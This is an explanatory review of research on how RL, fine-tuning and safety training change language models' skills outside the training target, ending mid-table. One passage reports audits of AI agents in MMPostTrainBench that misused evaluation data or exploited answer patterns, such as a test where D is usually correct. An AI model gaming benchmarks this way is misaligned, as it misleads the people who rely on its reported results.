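RL can also change a behaviour that it never rewards, because the behaviour is more common in rewarded answers. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. It restates the question in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, or 40% overall. If RL raises accuracy to 70% by making every correct answer more likely by the same factor, the model will restate the question 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time.

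Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the answer itself:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

Here w is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, and s measures how much of the trait that answer shows. The covariance is positive if w tends to be larger for answers with more of the trait.

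The researchers first tested this on a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. The reward never included the trait, but training made the trait more common when the researchers had linked it to good answers and less common when they had linked it to bad ones. Because they controlled the link, this is evidence that the link caused the change. The table shares no parameters between prompts, so such side effects can occur without gradient interference.

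They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions that each included another person's suggested answer. They varied how often the suggestion was right and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely matched how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model. This match mainly confirms their measurements, since the equation is true by definition. The equation also doesn't explain why a training step favours certain answers.

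### When other skills improve

The same mechanisms can also improve other skills. Two skills may have gradients that point in similar directions, or a habit that accompanies correct answers, such as checking each step, may help on other tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* presents a mathematical model in which RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the examples. If a strengthened strategy also works on another task, performance on that task can improve. This theory doesn't imply that RL always transfers better, and the paper's SFT-trained Qwen3 model beat its RL models on GPQA-Diamond, which was outside the training domain.

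Xie and colleagues found positive transfer when they trained Qwen3-8B with RL on three agent tasks together (household tasks in a text game, online shopping and database queries). The model's average score on eight other benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following, rose by 2.1 points. The standard deviation across three training runs was only 0.1, so the gain is unlikely to be random variation between runs. SFT on the answers of specialist teachers for the same tasks lowered that average by 2.0 points.

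Qwen3-8B gained 2.1 points after joint RL, but across four models and two sets of training tasks, the same kind of training lowered scores outside the training domains by 1.1 points on average. Comparing Qwen3-8B with its starting model supports the claim that training caused the gain, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The model may have learned strategies that are useful for both kinds of task, or it may only have become better at formatting its answers.

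## What targeted training did to other skills in experiments

A team can test how the data for one skill affects other skills by removing that data, retraining the model and comparing every score. Lambert and colleagues did this with the SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, removing one group of data at a time: real users' chatbot conversations (from the WildChat dataset), safety examples, problems written from the viewpoints of invented people ("personas"), or all the mathematics. The table shows the score of the model trained on all the data minus the score of the model trained without each group, so a positive number means that the group helped.

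| Benchmark | Real chats | Safety | Personas | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| PopQA | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.6 | +1.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| BigBenchHard | +2.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| DROP | +2.0 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| MATH | −0.3 | −1.1 | +1.4 | +8.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +12.1 |
| HumanEval | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
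| HumanEval+ | +0.7 | +1.8 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| IFEval | +2.7 | +1.8 | +19.2 | +2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +4.9 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Safety | −2.1 | +18.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Suite average | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +1.9 |

The mathematics and safety data had large effects on their own benchmarks and small, mixed effects elsewhere. The persona data is a better example of a hidden tradeoff. The team wrote it to teach mathematics, coding and precise instruction following, and all seven benchmarks outside those skills fell, by 0.8 points on average. The suite average still rose by 1.5 points, because IFEval alone added 1.6. (The paper lists GSM8K among the benchmarks that the persona data helped, but its table has GSM8K 0.6 points higher without it.)

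The team trained each ablation with only one seed. They trained the full recipe with five, and the suite averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The comparison uses the best of those five, which inflates every effect on the average by about 0.2 points. The gains of 1.2 to 2.1 points are still much larger than the 0.3-point spread between seeds.

The individual regressions are less certain. If the twelve benchmarks had equal and independent errors, the spread of the five averages would imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 points per benchmark, or 0.6 for a difference between two runs. By that rough standard, the 2.1-point drop on TruthfulQA from the persona data is probably real, and most of the other six drops could be due to chance. TruthfulQA scores also fell as the team added more of the full SFT mixture, which is further evidence that the drop is real. At 70 billion parameters, three seeds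 averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so a single ablation run at that size could easily have missed effects this small.

Targeted data can also fail to improve the skill it targets. In the preference-training stage, the team tried persona data for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Only the instruction-following set improved its target benchmark. The other two sets slightly lowered the suite average, so the team left them out.

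### Eight targets and six AI agents

Experienced researchers chose the data for Tülu 3, but in MMPostTrainBench, Liu and colleagues gave that job to AI agents. This makes it a good test of what happens when someone optimizes for one benchmark and has limited time to check the rest. All agents started from Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which accepts text, images, sound and video. For each of eight target tasks, an agent had eight GPUs and 24 hours to collect data, train the model and submit one checkpoint. It could query scores on development questions, but the test questions were hidden.

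Six agents made three independent attempts at each target, which gives 48 average scores. When an audit flagged an attempt for misusing evaluation data or exploiting answer patterns, Liu and colleagues replaced its score with the starting model's. Of the 48 averages, 25 (52.1%) were below the starting model's score.

That headline figure is weak evidence that training harmed other skills, since about half the scores would fall by chance even if training had no effect. Eleven of the 25 fell by less than a point. Some tests are also very small for detecting such changes. Video-MMMU has 202 test questions, and on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software bugs that come with images, the starting model fixed 11 of 480. The best agent gained 0.83 points there by fixing four more bugs.

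Five of the averages fell by more than 4 points, the worst by 11 on Video-MMMU. The only one to rise by more than 4 was Gemini 3.8 Flash's, which gained 5.0 points on JointAVBench, a test where D is nearly always the correct choice. The audit covered one of the model's three attempts and flagged it. The other two averaged 67.4%, against 59.9% for the starting model, but nobody checked them for the same shortcut.

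### What the agents' training did elsewhere

For each target, Liu and colleagues also tested one of the three submitted models on two benchmarks from other categories, drawn from MMMU-Pro (images), MMAR (audio) and JointAVBench (sound and video together). The table gives the average change in points on the two off-target benchmarks. The last row gives the agent's average change on the targets themselves.

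| Target | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (image) | +4.08 | +0.84 | −0.51 | +2.78 | −4.40 | −8.45 |
| MMAU (audio) | +1.71 | −1.06 | +1.26 | −1.43 | +0.04 | +4.75 |
| MMAR (audio) | −0.98 | −0.79 | −0.57 | −0.15 | +0.43 | +1.35 |
| Video-MMMU (video) | +1.18 | +1.01 | +0.39 | +1.86 | −1.17 | −2.95 |
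| VideoMME-v2 (video) | +0.82 | +0.76 | −0.42 | −1.08 | −1.50 | −0.08 |
| JointAVBench (sound and video) | −0.85 | +0.90 | +0.34 | −15.31 | −3.37 | −5.24 |
| OmniVideoBench (sound and video) | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.84 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −11.68 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (code) | +0.34 | −0.29 | −0.24 | +0.24 | +0.50 | −0.31 |
| Off-target, all rows | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.14 | −1.64 | −1.20 | −2.83 |
| Target, all tasks | +0.73 | +0.67 | −0.27 | −0.76 | +0.09 | −3.12 |

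An average of just two benchmarks can hide large differences between them. Qwen's average change of −4.40 points after image training combines a loss of 9.88 points on audio, about 66 of 668 questions, with a gain of 1.08 on sound and video. Gemini's −15.31 after training for JointAVBench combines a loss of 29.86 points on images with a loss of only 0.75 on audio. The audit had flagged this attempt, and a habit of answering D would lower scores on an image test with many options. But Qwen's flagged model chose D even more often and lost only 2.39 points on images, so the habit alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's drop.

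Most of the 96 individual off-target changes are too small to interpret. Even without training, the starting model's MMAR score differed by half a point between the target comparison (72.40%) and the off-target one (72.90%). If 15% of answers changed between right and wrong, the paired standard error would be 1.5 points on MMAR, 1.1 on MMMU-Pro and 0.9 on JointAVBench. With 96 comparisons, a strict Bonferroni threshold is about 3.5 standard errors, or roughly 5, 4 and 3 points respectively. Nine falls exceed it, of which six are from Claude Opus 4.8's models, two are from Qwen's, and one is Gemini's collapse on images. Several gains exceed it too, but nearly all are on JointAVBench, where a slight shift towards answering D would be enough to produce them.

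Liu and colleagues report that all six software-repair models scored higher than the starting model on images, by 0.12 to 1.67 points, and lower on audio, by 0.20 to 1.00. They conclude that training for software repair can affect audio understanding. The agreement among the six models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six were compared with a single measurement of the starting model. If that measurement was half a point too high on audio, most of the apparent losses would be due to that error.

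Even the nine large falls come from one training run each. Those models got worse, but the same agent might not have produced a worse model on another attempt.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol had the best results both on their targets and elsewhere, while Claude Opus 4.8 had the worst results on both, so the two bottom rows don't look like a trade of one skill for another. Some of the training was probably bad and damaged everything, including the skill it aimed at. With only six agents, the evidence is suggestive at best.

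### The better checkpoint that agents did not submit

Some losses came from choosing the wrong checkpoint. Liu and colleagues later scored the candidates from the MMMU-Pro attempts on the sealed test and compared the best one with the one submitted. The gap ranged from 0.94 points for Gemini and Qwen to 5.38 points for Claude Opus 5, which had trained a model that scored 48.63% but submitted one that scored 43.26%.

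Picking the best candidate by its test score favours lucky ones, so the gaps are somewhat too large. The 0.94-point gap is 11 questions and could be luck, but the 5.38-point gap is 63 questions and probably isn't.

Qwen's attempt shows why it is hard to choose which candidate to submit. Its three candidates answered 62, 62 and 59 of 137 development questions correctly, and scored 45.65%, 44.71% and 43.94% on the test. The development questions identified the weakest candidate but did not distinguish between the other two, and Qwen submitted the one that scored 44.71%.

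Liu and colleagues also built a framework that keeps the starting model unless a second set of development questions confirms an improvement. With it, Claude Opus 4.8's results improved by 5.63 points on MMAR, 1.92 on VideoMME-v2 and 7.75 on OmniVideoBench. All three new scores match the starting model's to two decimal places, so the agent probably submitted the untrained model. The framework's largest improvement therefore came from discarding harmful training, which any team can do by including the old checkpoint in its comparison.

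### RL on images and RL on text

*CFA* (2026), a paper on reducing forgetting in RL, reports that RL on one domain left the suite averages of vision-language models flat while scores for individual abilities fell by up to 67.4% of their original value. The worst losses were on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, and DocVQA, which tests answering questions about scanned documents. Gains on unrelated benchmarks in the same runs offset the losses in the average.

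The researchers then ran single-domain RL on four text-only models from two families. All four learned their target task, no off-target benchmark fell by more than 7.2%, and the suite averages moved by less than a point. Safety did not decline either. After RL on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, the same share as before.

### Training on human choices

The next experiment used data very unlike the data in ordinary benchmark suites. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained models to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. They used LoRA and trained the models only on the participants' responses.

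Training improved performance on the target task. It raised the probability that the eight Qwen3 and Llama models gave to the choice a participant made by about 20% on (geometric) average. Oh and Gobet also compared each model with its untrained version on general benchmarks. In the table, changes are in points, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. The last column averages 14 tests of formal planning.

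| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25* | −9 | −2 | −4* |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15* | −5 | −9 | −7* |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −6 | −2 | −5* |
| Qwen3 8B | −17* | +2 | −3 | −6* |
| Qwen3 14B | −12* | +2 | −3 | −5* |
| Llama 1B | −5* | −4 | −4 | −15* |
| Llama 3B | 0 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Llama 8B | −10* | +1 | −6 | −3 |

GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of the eight models. Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models have room for both abilities, while smaller ones face a harder tradeoff. The Qwen results partly support this. The smallest model lost about twice as much as the largest, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than the 4-billion-parameter one. Among the Llama models, the largest lost the most. The 1-billion-parameter Llama may have had little to lose because its score was already close to zero, which would explain why its 5-point fall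 was significant while the same fall in Qwen3 4B was not.

The lack of a statistically significant drop is weak evidence that a skill was unharmed. A 9-point fall on MMLU was not significant, so its standard error must have been more than 4 points. HellaSwag scores fell in all eight models, though not significantly in any of them, which suggests a small real loss.

Part of the GSM8K loss may come from a habit of answering briefly. Training on Psych-101 rewards short responses, typically a single letter, whereas word problems need written working. The study didn't retest the models in another format, which would have helped separate this habit from a loss of maths skill. Some of the odd results were gains, and the smallest Qwen model gained 56 points on a test of judgements about virtue. Oh and Gobet sensibly decline to interpret their ethics results, because scores rose for some models and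 subtests and fell for others.

Training for reasoning worsened prediction on the psychology experiments. NVIDIA's Nemotron 8B, a Llama model with general reasoning training, had an average prediction loss of 1.43 on them, compared with 0.92 for the base Llama 8B and 0.64 for the version trained on Psych-101.

### Opposing changes in one family of models

*Piccolo* (Ling, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes about 600 runs in the development of a family of decision models, which choose between supplied answers instead of writing text. Three of the models' scores cover general text decisions (Text), decisions inside AI agents, such as whether to permit a tool call (Harness), and decisions about processing data (Data). The paper compares a fixed training mixture with one that adjusted the share of each kind of example during training and one that also filtered individual examples.

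| Training data | Text | Harness | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 67.36 | 82.88 | 80.40 |
| Adjusted shares | 67.93 | 82.20 | 81.00 |
| Adjusted shares and filtering | 66.98 | 84.58 | 82.20 |

No version was best at everything, even though the shares differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. In another run, the team kept training on an unchanged pool for a million more examples. Data rose by 0.60 while Text fell by 1.29 and Harness by 1.69.

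In a third case, the score on arts questions fell from 55.19 to 52.66 after the team added training data for retrieval tasks. Only 3.1% of the training questions were about the arts. The team went back to the earlier checkpoint and trained two new versions, one with extra knowledge data and one with a balance of knowledge and arts data. The balanced version scored 0.70 points higher on arts and 0.30 points higher overall, but it didn't recover the whole loss.

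These numbers have no error bars, and many of the differences are tiny. The Data scores all move in steps of 0.2, as they would on a test of 500 questions, so the 0.60 gain would be three questions. The team also raised Text by 1.14 points and lowered Data by 3.00 without any training, by rearranging the input of a fixed model. Changes of a point or two in opposite directions are therefore poor evidence that two skills compete for the same parameters.

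The training loss would not have shown the decline in performance either. On 341 questions about agent and data work, it fell from 0.66 to 0.64 over one stage while the number of correct answers dropped by 13.

### Fewer tasks solved in many attempts

Most of the scores so far rest on one answer per question, though Tülu 3's two HumanEval scores allow ten attempts per task. Training can raise a single-answer score while leaving the model unable to solve tasks it used to solve occasionally. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on tasks for AI agents.

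The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. A model that succeeds in 4 of 128 attempts on a task has a pass@1 of 3.1% and a pass@32 of 69%. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, often called coverage when k is large.

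Oh and colleagues compared 14 pretrained models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks of tool use and online shopping. The post-trained models were better on one attempt. With up to 128 attempts per task, the pretrained models overtook them in most settings. The clearest case was Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Share of WebShop tasks | Pretrained | Post-trained |
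|---|---|---|
| Solved in all 128 attempts | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved in some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but more than tripled the share it never solved. The post-trained model solved 56.0% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), compared with 87.6% for the pretrained model. Oh and colleagues call this sharpening. The model concentrates on the approaches it already favours, which helps on tasks where they work but removes the variety that sometimes led to a solution on other tasks.

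The effect depended on model size. On WebShop, the original 4-billion-parameter Gemma never overtook its post-trained version within 128 attempts, but the original 31-billion-parameter model overtook its post-trained version after about three. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models start with more ways to solve a task, so they can lose more of them in post-training.

To summarize a whole curve in one number, they define how much a model gains from retries up to K attempts:

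S(K) = [sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k)] / [(K − 1) × (1 − pass@1)]

The sharpening tax is S(K) for the pretrained model minus S(K) for the post-trained one. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks. Suppose the pretrained model solves 20% of tasks in one attempt and 36% in two, while the post-trained model solves 50% and 55%. S(2) is then 0.2 for the pretrained model and 0.1 for the post-trained one, so the tax is 0.1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a positive tax can reflect either lost coverage or success after fewer retries, so pass@k itself is needed to distinguish them.

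The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the pretrained and post-trained models ran in different setups, each suited to its models. The pretrained models used a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on BFCL from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's default setup, because the lenient one made them worse, and ran with their reasoning mode off. Companies disclose too little about these models to tell which training stage caused the loss.

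A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on two puzzle games, Sokoban (pushing boxes) and FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling through the ice). Each number is a mean over five training seeds.

| Training | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
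| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO, adjusted temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, adjusted temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Ordinary RL raised pass@1 by 16 to 37 points on the game it trained for, but lowered pass@128 by 11 to 22 points. Testing the target skill with one attempt per task would have shown only the gain. The adjusted versions change the sampling temperature only during training, raising it on tasks the model keeps failing and lowering it on tasks it has mastered. They improved both measures over ordinary RL, so part of the loss is avoidable, but all of them still had a lower pass@128 than the untrained model.

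*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics or coding had its largest lasting losses on problems it had solved in 10% to 25% of attempts before training. Replay, in which the model trains again on earlier material, preserved more of its coverage.

Researchers disagree about how general this loss of coverage is. Oh and colleagues report that some earlier studies of mathematics and coding also found it, while others found that long RL training let models solve problems they previously couldn't. High coverage in mathematics can also include lucky final answers reached by faulty reasoning. Lost coverage matters mainly to users who can make many attempts and check them automatically, as in Wang's example of the two models.

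### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Large off-target losses were concentrated in a few runs or abilities in MMPostTrainBench and *CFA*, while Tülu 3's persona data lowered seven scores slightly even as its average rose. In both cases, a team has to look at individual benchmarks to find the losses. Tülu 3's ablations changed most other scores by less than 2 points, but training on the human choices in Psych-101 lowered some models' mathematics scores by more than 10. One possible reason is that every Tülu 3 run still included data for many other skills, while Psych-101 contained only psychology experiments. The models, training methods and benchmarks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the data mix was the cause.

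The results on model size seem to conflict. Oh and Gobet argue that larger models lose less, but Oh and colleagues found that larger models fell behind their pretrained versions sooner. Both could be true, because the first finding is about a skill other than the one targeted, measured with one answer, while the second is about coverage of tasks that post-training was supposed to improve. The evidence for the first finding is also uneven.

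The results on RL conflict more seriously. *CFA* found little forgetting in text models, as Shenfeld and colleagues had, and severe forgetting in vision-language models, as Luo and colleagues had. But the type of model alone doesn't explain the losses, because Verma's RL run on mathematics halved a text model's AIME score, and RL reduced coverage by between 11 and 22 points on the two puzzle games, which are also text tasks. The findings of little forgetting in text models apply to off-target benchmarks with a single scored answer, and they don't rule out losses within the target skill.

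## The alignment tax

Developers also train models to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse to help with harm. The alignment tax is what a model loses in other abilities as a result. Its size matters for safety as well as quality, because developers and customers have a reason to prefer an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at useful work.

### From a prompt to human feedback

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, reports one of the first tests of the alignment tax. The researchers used a prompt instead of training. Before each task, they placed 14 invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the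 smaller models significantly worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the alignment prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes. But changing the format of the passages affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

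OpenAI soon reported an alignment tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers contractors wrote, then used RL from human feedback, with a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of other answers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But after RL, performance fell below GPT-3's on HellaSwag, on French-to-English translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP.

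The remedy was to continue some pretraining during RL. In simplified form, the training maximized:

reward − β × KL + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

The KL term measures how far the model's answers to customers' prompts have moved from those it gave before RL. β sets the weight of this term, and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Adding pretraining text reduced the regressions on every dataset and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. Increasing β instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored DROP and SQuAD. One likely reason is that the KL term covers only customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

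Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that alignment training can raise larger models' benchmark scores. They applied RL from human feedback to Anthropic's models and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Small models' scores fell, a tax the researchers called "severe". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and scored about the same as before when it also included solved examples. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only benchmark that did not improve.

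If adding solved examples to the prompt gives the untrained model the same advantage, the larger models' bonus probably came from training that helped them recognize what a question required, without adding much knowledge.

Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment causes essentially no loss of performance in large models. InstructGPT seems to contradict this, since its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, still got worse on some benchmarks. But both results can be true, because the seven benchmarks Bai and colleagues used didn't include SQuAD, DROP or translation, the three on which InstructGPT's regressions persisted. An average over those seven therefore could not have detected the regressions.

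### Averaging the old and new parameters

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax at several points in a training run. The researchers taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell, so an early test would have shown a gain where a later one could have shown a loss.

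They then compared remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, LoRA, and training the model to keep its old token probabilities. All of these reduced forgetting but gave up some reward. One of the simplest remedies offered the best tradeoff, which was to average each parameter's values before and after alignment training:

averaged parameter = (1 − α) × old value + α × new value

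With α = 0.25, a parameter that training moved from 0.50 to 0.70 ends up at 0.55. For a given reward, averaged models generally kept more of their earlier abilities than models made with the other methods.

Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pretraining text, much as OpenAI had done, using up to four times as much text as alignment data. Averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. The replayed text was about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may explain why replay helped so little.

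The reason averaging works is less clear. Their theory, derived for a simplified classifier, is that the two models rely on partly different features and the average can use both sets where the tasks overlap. This fits the finding that averaging only the lower layers, those nearest the input, improved both reward and benchmark scores. The team therefore gave each block of layers its own α and chose values that maximized reward. This improved the tradeoff further, and the method also worked on the larger Mistral-7B.

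A team can try many values of α without retraining. But if it picks the value with the best benchmark score, that score will overstate the model's performance, as with any checkpoint chosen by its score.

### Refusals and reasoning

The largest reported taxes come from models trained to reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs each harmful question with the same short reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain, from other researchers, contains long reasoning for each question. The team then asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

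| Version | AIME'24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score almost in half, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average reasoning score by 7.1 points, although the SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

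The DirectRefusal losses are much too large to come from the choice of test questions. The model solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems, and its loss of 46 of the 198 GPQA questions is 4.8 standard errors even without a paired comparison. SafeChain's losses are 3 of the 30 AIME problems, 14 GPQA questions and 21 MATH500 problems. By the same unpaired calculation, the fall in its average is only 1.6 standard errors, because AIME has a third of the weight with only 30 problems. Pooling all 728 questions gives a loss of 38, or about 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain probably did some damage, but the amount is uncertain. With only one score per version, the results also don't show how much another training run would differ.

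The team repeated the GPQA and harmfulness tests on two other reasoning models. The table gives changes in points.

| Reasoning model | GPQA, SafeChain | GPQA, DirectRefusal | Harmful answers, SafeChain | Harmful answers, DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −7.1 | −23.2 | −29.6 | −59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.0 | −15.2 | −8.6 | −44.4 |
| LIMO-32B | −8.1 | −14.6 | +1.0 | −28.3 |

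DirectRefusal hurt the performance of all three models. With SafeChain, LIMO answered 16 fewer GPQA questions correctly without becoming any safer, while the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. They also noted that SafeChain made the DeepSeek model only slightly safer.

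### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a follow-up that shares an author with *Safety Tax*. They had the model rewrite the safety data before being trained on it. For each example, the model put the original reasoning into its own words, then did the same with the answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, a filter rejected it and kept the original text. The rest was ordinary SFT with unchanged settings.

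Three safety datasets were tested on s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to the one in *Safety Tax*. The reasoning score is the average score on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
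| None (starting model) | 57.8 | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal, 58% from R1-ACT and 20% from STAR-1. With STAR-1, the average rose even though the score on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, fell from 11.0 to 7.6. On the 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the reasoning average from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before safety training. But rewriting also reduced safety. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests that includes attempts to trick the model, safe responses fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

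Two further experiments support the explanation that unfamiliar text lowers accuracy. Training on more of the original DirectRefusal data lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%, though this also meant more training steps. The second experiment is better evidence because it fixed the total at 600 examples. Increasing the share of rewritten examples from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. But rewriting changes the examples' length and variety as well as their familiarity to the model. Xie and colleagues also measured the model's drift by comparing its mathematics answers before and after safety training. A model that has become worse at mathematics will give different answers, so part of the link between drift and lost accuracy follows from how drift was measured.

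The lowest score in the first experiment and the starting score in the second both appear to come from 600 unmodified examples, yet they differ by 12.6 points. Results may therefore vary considerably between training runs, although the largest effects of rewriting exceed this gap.

Part of the measured tax probably comes from refusals and missing or unreadable answers rather than lost reasoning. Random guessing on MMLU-Pro would score about 10%, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%. A score that low suggests missing or unreadable answers, and a limit of 5,000 tokens per response may have contributed. Xie and colleagues also found that their models kept repeating refusal phrases from the training data. They say this is why the mathematics answers shared so few words with the original model's, which implies that some of the apparent loss in mathematical ability was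 due to refusals.

They then trained a small low-rank update, similar to LoRA, at a lower learning rate. The rewritten DirectRefusal data raised safety to 98.7% with no measured loss in reasoning, which averaged 59.2, slightly above the starting model's 57.8. The original data left safety at 38.3% under the same settings.

### Safety training with rewards

SafeChain and DirectRefusal both train models on example responses. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead relies mainly on RL. After a short warm-up on 100 harmful prompts, the model writes its own reasoning and answers, and another model grades them on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions with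 their own rewards.

To prevent safety training from undoing reasoning, the method compares the two gradients. If their dot product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient g_s with:

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

Suppose the safety gradient is g_s = (3, 1) and the reasoning gradient is g_r = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of g_r is 5, so the corrected gradient is (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with g_r is zero, so a small step no longer raises the reasoning loss. The corrected step keeps 98% of the original step's effect on the safety loss.

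The correction removes the effect proportional to the step size but leaves the effect of curvature, so Sun and colleagues' proof is more limited than their claim that it effectively eliminates the tax. The correction also protects only the skills covered by the reasoning data. The method prioritizes data that conflicts least with safety training, which preserves more of the safety gradient but leaves out the examples that most need protection.

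The results are still much better than those in *Safety Tax*. The general score below is the average of five mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks, and the models are DeepSeek reasoning models.

| Model size | Safety, before | Safety, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
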